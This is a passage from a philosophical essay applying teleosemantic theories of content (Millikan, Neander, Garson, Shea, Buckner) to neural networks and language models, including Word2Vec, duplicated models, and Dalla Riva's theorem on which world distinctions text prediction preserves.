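The same disagreement can arise over a network. Suppose most of the horses in a training set wear saddles, and one unit responds to saddles. Later layers use its signal to make the label "horse" more probable, which lowers the loss only when the photograph shows a horse, assuming the labels are accurate. On Millikan's theory, the unit represents horses, so its response to a saddle on a fence is an error. On Neander's theory, it represents saddles, so that response is correct and the error occurs when later layers use it as a sign of a horse.

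The theories may therefore also locate the horse unit's error differently. If training strengthened the unit's response to an outline that horses share with cows at night, Neander's theory implies that the unit represents the outline correctly. Neander's supporters argue that this fits the science of vision, in which the visual system is thought to represent visible surfaces before anything hidden behind them. It is also useful to a researcher who wants to know which part of a network to repair. Millikan's theory is more useful for explaining why the network has the unit at all.

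Fodor's theory seemed to imply that the horse unit was about pixel patterns, and Neander has a rule to avoid this. If selection favoured responding both to a distant thing and to something nearer in the causal chain, and responding to the nearer thing was the means of responding to the distant one, then the content is the distant thing. Training strengthened the response to certain pixel patterns because this was a way of responding to saddles, not the other way round. But her theory is meant only for perception. Thoughts about tomorrow aren't caused by tomorrow, so concepts like that need some further explanation.

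### Whether gradient descent selects

Both theories need a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is one, since it retains weights that reduce prediction error much as evolution retains traits that increase fitness. The main difference they see is that mutations are random whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss, but they consider this irrelevant because both processes create a goal, along with normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Millikan's definition supports them, since it includes no condition on where new variants come from.

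It does mention rivals, which is a bigger problem. Natural selection works on a population whose members leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent usually works on one network, which has no offspring, and changes all its weights slightly at every step. The gradient for a weight does compare the network with a version of it in which that weight is slightly larger, but this version is only part of a calculation and is never built.

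Successive versions of a network arguably meet Millikan's requirement of copying. She counts one thing as a copy of another if it has certain features because the other had them, and would have had different features if the other had. Each weight in a network starts from its previous value, so later versions depend on earlier ones in this way. The Earth's orbit also passes the test, since the Earth would be in a different place this year if it had been in a different place last year. Millikan requires selection as well as copying partly to avoid giving functions to cycles like this, so the question about gradient descent is whether it involves anything equivalent to the rivals in selection.

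Garson designed his theory for cases without offspring. It requires only that an activity helped a trait last longer than alternatives in the same population. His main example is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if both eyes are covered, so lack of use can't be the whole explanation. The active synapses seem to displace the inactive ones, and Garson concludes that the surviving synapses acquire the function of doing whatever let them outlast the others.

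Requiring competition also keeps the theory from assigning functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but one rock's survival normally makes no difference to another's, so they aren't a population in Garson's sense. Neander objected that rocks in a pile grind each other down. Garson replied that each member of a real population affects many others. Roloff is not convinced that anyone has yet defined a population in a way that excludes the rocks, and argues that functions that come from mere persistence are at best a marginal case.

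Garson wrote about brains, but his test can be tried on a network. Suppose two units both respond to horses, and the network turns a weighted sum of their activations into a probability for the label "horse". With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the gradient for each unit's weight on a photograph of a horse is:

gradient = (probability of "horse" − 1) × the unit's activation

If the probability is 0.5 and both activations are 1, each gradient is −0.5 and both weights grow. Once the first unit has raised the probability to 0.99, the gradient is −0.01, so the second unit's weight grows fifty times more slowly than before. This is something like competition, but the second unit doesn't disappear. A connection with no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so its weight doesn't change.

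Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.01%, a connection that does nothing useful loses more than 99% of its strength in 50,000 steps. A useful connection keeps its strength because weakening it raises the loss, and the gradient then strengthens it again. Training with weight decay retains connections because of what they do while others fade, which is close to what Garson requires.

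Garson contrasts selection with Hebb's rule, by which two neurons become more likely to fire together after one has often activated the other. He holds that this rule alone creates no functions. Gradient descent is different because the change it makes to a connection depends on how that connection affects the output. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is, roughly, whatever it does that explains why it is there. Many states in trained networks would meet that condition, but it is too broad. Wright's original formula implies that if a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip has the function of letting the current through.

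Shea's theory requires less than Garson's. According to Landau and Keren, it relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier teleosemantics, so that a history of successful use can take the place of natural selection. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, had already applied this kind of view to neural networks, treating clusters of activations as vehicles whose content depends partly on the circumstances in which they developed. If learning from feedback is enough, gradient descent qualifies without any argument about populations. Shea's requirement seems more reasonable, because a state's past effects can explain why it exists even if it had no rivals, and selected functions were attractive because they provided this explanation.

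Millikan includes learning in another way, by allowing a mechanism with a function to pass on derived functions to what it produces. The brain's ability to select synapses evolved because it adapts animals to their surroundings, so the synapses it selects have the derived function of adapting the animal to its surroundings. One could argue similarly that developers copy training programs from project to project because these programs produce accurate networks. The functions would then depend on what developers want, which again invites Fodor's objection about the teacher's intentions. But a sheepdog's herding instinct has a function even though breeders chose which dogs to breed, and similarly, the developers' role wouldn't imply that the network's states mean only what somebody takes them to mean.

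*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* raises a more general objection, that selection can fix a state's content only once other parts of the system already use the state in an organised way, so teleosemantics can't explain how representation begins. At the start of training, a network's later layers have random weights and don't yet use any unit in an organised way. But gradient descent adjusts a unit and the layers that take input from it at the same time, so their use of the unit can develop along with its response. Even if that doesn't fully explain how representation begins, the objection doesn't settle what a finished network's states are about.

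None of this shows that any particular unit has a function. A researcher could look for a unit's function by saving copies of the network throughout training and disabling the unit in each. If this raises the loss mainly on photographs of horses, training probably kept the unit partly because it registers horses. If disabling the unit never makes a difference, the unit is more likely a by-product. The Othello edits described earlier are strong evidence of how the finished network uses its board state, but only indirect evidence of why training produced that state.

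### Buckner's forward-looking alternative

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, doubts that a state's history can determine what it represents. He mainly criticises Dretske's later theory, in which learning gives a state control over behaviour because it indicates something, and indicating that thing becomes its function. If indicating requires certainty, as in Dretske's original definition, the learner cannot make mistakes while learning. If it doesn't, the state indicates many things at once, and rewards depend only on how well each of these correlates with success.

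Buckner proposes that a state is about whatever it reliably tends to track better as the system learns from failed predictions. For example, someone who bites into a wax apple is surprised, and becomes a little better at telling apples from imitations. On this view, the state that the wax apple triggered was about apples even before the bite, because learning from such mistakes tends to make it track apples better.

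A researcher could test this by continuing to train the network with cows at night among the photographs and watching the horse unit. If the unit's response to these cows faded, that would favour "horse" as its content. If the unit kept responding and later layers learned to tell the animals apart by other means, that would favour a broader content. But the researcher chooses the new photographs and their labels, and a different choice might change the unit differently. Buckner appeals to the most likely stable future, and an animal's surroundings are less open to choice than a network's training data.

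The theory also fits some networks better than others. It relies on the system's ability to detect its own errors, and it assigns content at the level of a whole agent. An image classifier doesn't detect its own errors, since the training program compares its answers with labels that people supplied. Next-token prediction is closer to what Buckner's theory describes because the correction comes from the text. But most models in use have fixed weights, so it isn't clear that their states are still getting better at tracking anything. Buckner allows for several kinds of content, and simple systems may have only the simpler ones.

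### What a word embedding describes

The theory is easiest to see at work in a small algorithm. Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, learns word vectors, which are also called embeddings. In one version, the program repeats these steps over a large collection of text:

1. Remove a word from a sentence, such as "horse" from "the horse galloped away".
2. Average the vectors of the words around the gap.
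3. Compare this average with a second vector for each word in the vocabulary, and turn the results into probabilities.
4. Adjust the vectors by gradient descent so that "horse" becomes more probable in that gap.

The comparison in the third step multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the products, which gives each word a score:

probability of a word = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all words

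This is why words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* analyses an algorithm of this type using a consumer-based theory like Millikan's. An Umeå University summary of a talk on the same project identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec. The natural candidate for the consumer is the step that calculates the probabilities. This step succeeds when the vectors fit the contexts in which words occur. Whether horses really gallop affects it only through what people write. Mallory concludes that the vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear.

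This gives a clear standard for when a vector is wrong. If nearly everyone wrote about whales as fish, a vector for "whale" far from the one for "fish" would misrepresent how people use the word, and a vector close to it would be correct even though whales are not fish.

Mallory also classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for those that describe and direct at once. The beaver's splash can be understood as both a report of danger and an order to dive. Similarly, an embedding would describe a word's contexts and direct the calculation of probabilities. Mallory further argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". On Mallory's account, the change from "king"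 to "queen" presumably corresponds to a difference in the words' contexts, such as appearing near "she" more often than near "he", and not to a difference between kings and queens.

So a state can have a selected function, a content and the capacity for error without being about anything outside text. Word2Vec has no attention heads and is not trained on reward, and a larger model's states may have acquired other functions.

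### A duplicate with no history

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, would talk and act like the original, but on a theory of selected functions his thoughts would not be about anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, calls this "an arguably bad result".

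Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained language model whose random initial weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. The two models would produce exactly the same text. They accept that the untrained model's states would nevertheless have no content, because nothing would make some of its outputs successes and others failures. They add that a short period of further training would begin to give its states functions.

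In a second case, a model that has only been pre-trained happens to end up with the same weights as one that was also post-trained. They hold that the first model's states have only the content that pre-training can give, so the two identical models would differ in what some of their states are about.

If this answer is right, researchers could not tell such models apart with any probe or intervention. They would need the training records as well as the weights. The horse unit in one network might misrepresent a cow while the same unit in its exact duplicate misrepresented nothing. The suggestion about further training is also complicated, because a duplicate of a well-trained model already has a low loss, and more training of the same kind would hardly change it. Any functions it gained would have to come from training keeping its weights where they were.

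Shea replies to this kind of objection by asking why anyone attributes content at all. He considers three possible reasons, and finds that two support a role for history and the third is consistent with it. History might matter if content is supposed to explain success, since the trained model is accurate because training kept what worked, while the duplicate is accurate by coincidence, at least at first. Papineau replies that teleosemantics, like the theory that water is H₂O, needs to fit the actual world and not every imaginable case.

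The AI researcher Abram Demski disagrees in the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. Demski ties a thing's meaning to what it is optimised to reflect, and distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. A thing is historically optimised if some process in its past optimised it. It is structurally optimised if one can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose, as one can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised to match the world, so Demski is comfortable saying that they have meaning. The duplicate model's states would have meaning for the same reason.

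The structural view also gives meaning to some accidental patterns, such as "1+1=2" briefly formed by gas particles, which may happen somewhere in the universe. Demski regards the choice between the two views as "a take-your-pick situation" and considers the discussion too loose for firm conclusions. A commenter on the post, James Diacoumis, suggests a compromise in which a state has content only if one mechanism produces it and another uses it. This requirement excludes the gas pattern but includes Swampman's states. Diacoumis concedes, however, that without a history there may be many candidates for the mechanism whose use matters.

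The structural view has another problem, which is more relevant to real networks. If the best account of a state's purpose is the one that best predicts its behaviour, then "registers horses or cows at night" is a better account than "registers horses", because it predicts every response of the horse unit. The disjunction problem then returns, unless simplicity outweighs the better fit. The historical view at least offers a reason to prefer "registers horses", even though it predicts the unit's responses less accurately.

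The historical view is therefore the better choice for judging actual models. Nobody will ever encounter a trained model that arose by chance, and a copied model keeps the original's history, since its weights come from the original.

### From feeding and fleeing to language

Cojocariu objects to extending teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining animals without language, whose states evolved to serve functions such as feeding and fleeing. Training a language model selects for adequate language instead. Any connection with the world in the model's history comes from people, in particular the raters who judge its answers. Cojocariu regards this connection as borrowed from them, unlike the close coupling between an animal and its food.

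The definition of a selected function doesn't mention food or danger, and biologists and philosophers already apply the idea to antibodies and synapses. Lowering the loss explains why a network's weights are as they are, much as helping an animal feed explains why it has certain traits. To that extent the theory applies to networks, including to the horse unit, whose training had nothing to do with language.

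But Cojocariu is right that the theory's success with animals doesn't show which functions a language model's states have. An animal goes hungry if it misjudges where its food is, whereas a model in pre-training can do well by repeating a mistake that is common in its training text. Cojocariu also claims that no test conducted in language can distinguish grounding from great skill with language. That is plausible for tests that only question a model and read its answers, but it is a weaker objection to a method that examines which internal states training kept and what those states tracked when they lowered the loss.

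## Deciding between text and the world as what a language model tracks

Suppose a town's bridge has closed, and a language model has an internal state that makes "closed" more probable after "The bridge is". Pre-training kept this state because it lowered the loss, and we can describe how it did so in two ways. On the text reading, the state helped by predicting a word, so it represents a pattern in text, namely that "closed" tends to come next in passages like this one. On the world reading, the state helped by tracking what led people to write that word, so it represents the bridge as closed.

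Whether a model's state represents text or the world determines what counts as an error. Suppose a state represents a bridge as closed, and the bridge reopens but everyone keeps writing that it is closed. The state is correct if it represents what people write, but wrong if it represents the bridge itself. Williams describes content that is only about language as shallow, but takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text also represent things in the world.

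### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models track the world rather than text in limited domains. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are whatever it achieves by predicting tokens. Whether a prediction succeeds depends only on text. But an ultimate function could be to describe a situation accurately, and success at that depends on the situation.

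Those who think a language model tracks the world first need a causal link between the two, and they find it in the people who wrote the training text. Even the form of a text can reflect what it describes. For example, "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists events in the order they happened. The link is indirect, but so are many of the links between people and the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it, because they have heard or read about it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that such indirect links are common, and says the difficulty is whether a model's functions could concern the world.

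Cojocariu rejects the comparison with people. He holds that people are connected to their surroundings before they have any language, and that language coordinates with that connection but does not create it. Someone who learns about uranium from a book already has such a connection to other things, whereas a language model has only the text. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model's complete dependence on other people's reports makes it substantially different from the biological case. The causal chain remains intact, but their argument depends more on the claim about functions.

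Their argument for that claim is about efficiency. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose a body of text covers 1,000 situations, and people can describe each one in the same 10,000 ways. A model that memorised every description would have to store 10 million items, while one that learned the situations and the forms of description separately would need only 11,000. Training should favour states that track the hidden variable behind the text, here the situation, because they allow good predictions with fewer resources.

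Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from a mathematical link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token the probability q, a program can store that token in about −log₂ q bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. The model's average loss in bits is therefore the average number of bits per token in the compressed text. They argue that when text comes from a structured domain, the best compression follows the causal structure that produced the text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal representation of the board helped it predict legal moves.

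The argument makes it plausible that training favours states that track some hidden variable, but it doesn't establish which one. Writers' beliefs about the bridge are also a hidden variable behind many different sentences, and when the belief and the fact differ, the belief predicts the text better. The link with compression doesn't help decide between them, because compression measures how good the predictions are and not how the model makes them.

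This is probably why games are the best case for the world reading. The moves so far determine the position, and the rules determine which moves can follow. If the record contains only legal games, a writer's false belief can't change the text without also changing the position. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is much messier, and expect pre-training to produce content about the world only where the text provides the right kind of learning signal.

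They also suggest that a model can acquire functions concerning the world while it is in use. A prompt might pair colour words with points in a colour space, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100], and then ask for the point that matches a new word. Whether the answer is right depends on the colour. Some researchers have found that models trained on sequences can do something like gradient descent within their layers as they process such examples, so the examples could select which activations shape the answer. But this is a weaker sense of selection than the one that gives hearts their function. The weights don't change, so a correct answer about cyan doesn't explain why the model has the states that produced it.

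### The co-occurrence reading

The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies the same family of theories and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting the selection-history requirement, and that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, or statistics on which words appear together. It also argues that fine-tuning redirects the states towards human beliefs rather than the world.

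A theory of selected functions might lead to this view. In pre-training, a state lowers the loss by matching the text, even where the text is wrong about the bridge. If a state's function is whatever explains why training kept it, that function seems to be matching the text. Mallory reached a similar conclusion about the vectors in Word2Vec.

The conclusion is less secure for larger models. "Co-occurrence statistics" could mean simple counts of which words appear near each other, and experiments could refute the claim that a model's states track those counts. The term could also mean any regularity in token sequences, which would cover everything a model can learn from text, including the rules of Othello. It would then no longer exclude a state that tracks the board. Inferring from the training objective alone that the states are about tokens would be the redescription fallacy that Millière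 and Buckner warn against.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent in matters concerning the world without representing it, at least when that competence is understanding. If that is right, a model's good answers about bridges are not evidence against the view that it tracks text rather than the world. Deciding between the two views requires a more precise account of what prediction selects for.

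### The cost of merging two states of the world

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about which differences in the world a model must keep track of to predict text as well as possible. An encoding assigns a code to every state of the world and may give several states the same code, which merges them. A predictor then receives the code and the text so far. The theorem gives the lowest average loss that any such predictor can reach:

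lowest loss = H(Y | C, W) + average over contexts c of [ Σₓ πₓ × JSₓ(c) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the state of the world, C is the context (the text so far) and Y is the next token.
- H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty about the next token that remains when both the context and the state of the world are known. No encoding can remove it.
- x is one of the codes, and πₓ is the total probability of the states that share it.
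- JSₓ(c) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much those states disagree about the next token in context c. One finds it by averaging the states' next-token probabilities, weighted by how likely each state is, taking the entropy of that average, and subtracting the average of the states' own entropies.

The average over contexts weights each one by its frequency in training. The second term arises because a predictor given only the code can do no better than average the probabilities of all the states the code covers. That average is exact if the states give the same probabilities and introduces error otherwise. The term is therefore zero exactly when the encoding merges only states that give the same probabilities in every context with nonzero probability in training.

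Suppose the bridge in the earlier example is open in one state of the world and closed in the other, the two states are equally likely, and an encoding merges them. In 10% of contexts, the text is about the bridge. If the bridge is open, the next token in those contexts is "open" with probability 0.9 and "closed" with probability 0.1, because some writers are mistaken. If it is closed, the probabilities are reversed. In all other contexts, the next-token probabilities are the same in both states.

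1. When the predictor knows the state of the bridge, its uncertainty in a context about the bridge is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.469 bits.
2. When it doesn't, its best prediction is the average, 0.5 for each word, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.
3. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence in those contexts.
4. Such contexts occur 10% of the time, so merging the states costs 0.1 × 0.531, or about 0.053 bits per token.

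If the training text never mentions the bridge, the cost is zero and nothing in the loss favours keeping the two states apart.

A language model never receives the state of the world directly, so its encoding of that state needs a further definition. Dalla Riva imagines giving the model a piece of text as evidence for each state, such as a report that the bridge has closed. The model merges two states if, in almost every training context, it makes the same predictions after the evidence for either one. This defines an encoding by the model's outputs and doesn't identify any unit or direction inside the model.

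### Differences that no text can show

Some states of the world differ in ways that never affect what anyone writes. Dalla Riva calls two states linguistically equivalent if every possible context gives the same next-token probabilities in both. For example, Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon. If nobody counted and nothing ever depended on it, text is the same either way, and no amount of it could train a model to tell which was true. A creature with other senses might distinguish linguistically equivalent states, as Caesar's barber could have done in principle by counting.

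If two states are not linguistically equivalent, some possible training text would separate them, but the actual training text may not. A model trained only on cookbooks would have no reason to distinguish an open bridge from a closed one, although plenty of other sentences do. Adding text can separate states that the old text did not, and it preserves existing separations as long as the old text keeps some share of the total.

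Williams's case of the Polish capital shows that this is a matter of degree. Suppose the capital moves to Kraków. If nobody ever writes anything different as a result, the world after the move is linguistically equivalent to one in which it never happened. If a few people write about it, the two states differ in a small share of contexts, and a model that merges them predicts text slightly worse. How much worse depends on how often and how strongly the text differs, not on how important the move is. Whether the model's states are about text or the world, training does little to make it track a fact that few people mention.

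### Which distinctions a model should lose first

Keeping states apart may itself have a cost, because a network has limited capacity and training may favour simpler solutions. Dalla Riva models this by adding a penalty for complexity:

total cost = lowest loss + β × H(code)

H(code) is the entropy of the codes, which is higher when an encoding makes more distinctions, and β is the price of each bit of that entropy in bits of loss. Splitting one code into two lowers the total cost only if

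average Jensen-Shannon divergence > β × h(λ)

where λ is the share of the merged states' probability that goes to one of the two new codes, and h(λ) is the entropy of that division. For the two equally likely states of the bridge, h(λ) is 1 bit. The split is therefore worthwhile as long as β is below 0.053. If only 1% of contexts were about the bridge, the limit would be 0.0053. As the price of complexity rises, a model should lose the distinctions with the smallest gain relative to their cost before it loses the others.

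Two models that both reach the lowest loss with the simplest possible encoding must merge exactly the same states, but the distances between codes can differ from one model to the other. This fits the evidence, described earlier, that different models agree better on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are, although the theorem doesn't show that this is why they agree.

A model's failure to distinguish two states can go unnoticed until the model is used in new contexts. Suppose the training text never mentioned the bridge, and users then ask about it in 10% of contexts. A model that merged the two states now has at least the 0.053 bits per token of extra loss that it avoided in training. Two models with equally good training losses may also answer differently, one always favouring "open" and the other "closed", because nothing in training determined how they should answer.

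If a model with fixed weights makes the same predictions after the evidence for either state, whatever else the prompt contains, then no prompt can make it distinguish the two states. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it limits what Coelho Mollo and Millière can expect from examples in a prompt. The examples can draw on distinctions the model already makes but can't add new ones. Asking a model to reason step by step may still improve its answers by making an existing distinction easier to use.

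### Tests on small models

Dalla Riva tested these predictions on very small language models and on simpler cases where every quantity could be calculated exactly. In many of the tests, the "states of the world" were languages, and the texts were translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, split into short runs of characters. In the exact calculations, the extra loss from merging languages equalled the Jensen-Shannon term, as the theorem requires. As the set of contexts grew, the number of distinguishable groups of languages rose from one to two, three and then five.

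Dalla Riva also increased the penalty on complexity in steps and calculated which languages the best encoding merged at each one. The mergers matched the predictions of the rule for splitting a code exactly for the *Commedia*, and with one exception for the *Manifesto*. The rule covers only one merger at a time, and each merger changes the trade-off for the next, so the rule isn't guaranteed to predict the whole sequence.

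These results check the mathematics rather than the behaviour of trained networks. To study trained networks, Dalla Riva trained models on English, French and German and tested them on other text. Their loss was higher on Italian and Finnish, and highest on the Voynich manuscript, a document in an undeciphered script. Disagreement between the models rose in the same order. This result fits the theory but gives it little support, because almost any account of learning predicts that a model will do worse on languages it has never seen.

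Two further experiments used program code in Lisp, a language in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. In the first, some training examples ended with a label marking whether the brackets balanced. As the share of training with labels rose from none to all, the models' loss on the label fell from 25.6 to 0.19. Much of that fall could come from learning to produce the label, since a model trained without labels had never seen one.

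The second experiment is more informative because it used no labels. Dalla Riva varied how much of the Lisp code in training kept its brackets, then measured how much better the models predicted valid code than code with shuffled brackets. A score of zero means they predicted both equally well.

| Share of code with brackets | Score for distinguishing valid from shuffled code |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.002 |
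| 10% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.78 |

Next-token prediction can therefore make a model sensitive to a distinction that nobody labelled, even when only a tenth of the code shows it. But whether brackets balance and which language a passage is in are both properties of the text, so a supporter of the text reading can accept all these results. An experiment could help decide between the readings only if it involved states of the world that could change while some of the text about them stayed the same, such as whether a bridge is open, which can change before newspapers report it.

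### How later training can restore a distinction

How much merging two states worsens prediction depends on how often the training text separates them, so adding suitable text can restore a lost distinction. Suppose pre-training never mentions the bridge, half the contexts in post-training do, and post-training makes up a share α of all training. The gain from distinguishing the two states is then α × 0.5 × 0.531 bits. If β is 0.01, this gain exceeds the penalty for keeping the distinction once α is above about 3.8%, so a fairly small amount of well-chosen text could be enough.

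This calculation treats the two kinds of training as a single mixture, as Dalla Riva's proof does. On that assumption, post-training can separate states but can never merge states that pre-training kept apart. In practice, post-training follows pre-training, and a network can lose abilities that its latest training no longer exercises. The guarantee therefore may not hold for a real model, although the basic point that post-training can restore distinctions seems sound.

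Dalla Riva describes another process that could preserve distinctions which next-token prediction hardly rewards. Developers test finished models, keep the better ones and build new models from them. If the tests depend on whether code runs or a proof is valid, developers are more likely to build on models that track such things. In a simulation of this process, the average share of code with brackets in the models' training rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations, because models trained on more of this code did better on the test.

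Selection among models involves competing models and something like offspring, both of which gradient descent lacks. Dalla Riva compares gradient descent to an organism's development and applies selection only to whole models. On a strict view of selected functions, this makes the choice between models a better source of functions than training. But selection among models is slow and coarse, since developers compare a modest number of models that each contain a vast number of states. Actual AI development also may not meet the simulation's assumptions, such as that the tests stay roughly the same over time.

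### Useful and accurate perception

An older version of this dispute concerns animals. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution rewards perception for being useful, and that useful perception generally isn't accurate. *The Interface Theory of Perception* reports simulations in which accurate perceptions were never fitter than equally complex perceptions tuned to fitness, and usually died out. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine by hiding how it works.

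For example, a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty water will lose them if the water is too fresh or too salty. If the frog can have only a few different perceptions of water, it does best to perceive pools as "good" or "bad", with very fresh and very salty water perceived as the same. A frog that perceived the order of saltiness correctly would use some of its few perceptions on differences that don't matter to its eggs.

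Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned the claim into a theorem that compares two strategies. The "Truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of the world behind each perception and chooses the option whose estimated state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all possible states, weighting each payoff by the state's probability.

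Suppose one pool looks blue and another looks red. Blue pools have a 0.4 probability of being too fresh (payoff 0), a 0.3 probability of being ideal (payoff 10) and a 0.3 probability of being a little too salty (payoff 8). Red pools always have a payoff of 3. Truth estimates that the blue pool is too fresh, so it chooses the red one. Fitness-only chooses the blue pool because its expected payoff is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.4.

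The example also shows why the theorem supports less than its title suggests. Both strategies use the same perceptions, and Fitness-only requires the probability of each state of the world. It wins because it uses all of those probabilities, while Truth discards everything except the most likely state. The result is a good reason not to act on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that a successful animal's states carry no information about the world. The simulations and the argument about the frog's few perceptions support Hoffman's view better.

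Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, replied that animals use the same perceptions for many purposes. If the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell very fresh pools apart from very salty ones. It would go hungry if its perceptions were tuned only to finding good water for its eggs, and it would lay its eggs in the wrong pools if they were tuned only to finding larvae.

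They tested this with simulated agents that saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. They counted an agent's perception as accurate if all the amounts it saw as one colour were lower than all the amounts it saw as the other. In every generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices each, and the more successful ones had more offspring. The agents knew which task they faced and could change their choices accordingly, but they couldn't change which colour they saw each amount as. After 1,500 generations, the researchers checked whether the most common way of perceiving was accurate. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of tasks.

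| Number of possible tasks | Runs in which accurate perception was most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Accurate perception almost always won when the agents had many tasks, but with one task it won only when the best payoffs were towards one end of the range. The usual winners were accurate only in that they separated the lower half of the amounts from the upper half. The result also depends on Berke and colleagues' assumption that the agents can't adjust their perceptions to the task at hand, which psychologists dispute for human vision.

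In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva explained both results mathematically. Selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions that an animal's tasks require, which may be few for one task and many for thousands. The theorem about language models applies the same idea to text, treating each context as a separate task and the model's fixed weights as the equivalent of fixed perception. Pre-training contains an enormous number of different contexts, so a language model is much closer to the simulations with many tasks than to those with one.

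The comparison supports the claim that pre-training keeps many real differences, not just the few that suit a narrow purpose. It gives only limited support to the view that a language model tracks the world. Both of the frog's tasks depend on how salty the water is, whatever anyone believes about it, while all of a language model's pre-training tasks depend on what people write. Adding more tasks of that kind preserves more of the differences that show up in text, but it never rewards the model for being right when the writers are wrong.

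### From a kept distinction to a content

The theorem describes the best possible encoding, which real training may not find. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss or that it minimises the full objective, which includes the complexity penalty. He does prove that, under certain assumptions, a model with nearly optimal loss on enough data will have an encoding that never merges states of the world that the training text distinguishes. But the amount of data required grows with the number of possible encodings. Even 20 states can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways, so he regards this guarantee as mainly conceptual.

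Even if a model reached the optimum, we would learn only which states of the world its predictions distinguish. We would still need probes and interventions to find the internal state responsible. The model could also distinguish two states and still write misleading text about them, because the theorem concerns the information available to the predictions, not the honesty of the text.

A complete list of the distinctions a model keeps would not settle whether its states represent the world or text. Under the theorem's definition, training separates two states of the world exactly when they lead to different text. So a code that covers the states in which the bridge is closed also covers the states in which people tend to write "closed". At the optimum, both readings predict the same codes and the same loss. They differ only on whether a code is mistaken when the reports about the bridge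 are wrong.

The reason the text is predictable gives some reason to choose between the two readings. Suppose hundreds of people see the bridge and write about it independently. A passage by one of them helps to predict a sentence by another because the same closed bridge caused both. An explanation of the model's success that left out the bridge would not explain why they agree, so there is a good case for the world reading. If instead they all copied one newspaper without looking, the newspaper explains their agreement, even if the bridge never closed. The model could receive identical text in both cases and end up with identical weights.

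## Choosing between features that training never separated

A closed bridge and a newspaper report of its closure lie at different points on the chain of causes that leads to a model's training text. Two features can also lie at the same point and always occur together. If every horse in a set of photographs stands on grass, a network can learn to label horses by responding to the horse, the grass or a mixture of the two, and all three methods will score equally well in training. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades, usually using the example of a frog.

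### What the frog's state is about

A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) simplifies the mechanism so that each of a set of retinal cells triggers a strike at one location. A passing fly makes the cell for its location fire, but so does a pellet moving on a wire, and the frog snaps at both. When the pellet triggers the cell, the signal is false if it means that a fly is there, but true if it means that something small, dark and moving is there. The signal might also mean that food is there, or only that a certain pattern of light has fallen on the retina.

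On Millikan's theory, the cell's signal means that there is food at the right place. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is because the prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog, uses the signal, and past strikes fed the frog only when there was food at the right place.

On Neander's theory, the frog's visual states represent a small, dark, moving thing. They can't represent food, because the frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet therefore makes no mistake about what it sees. Mistakes are still possible, because a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

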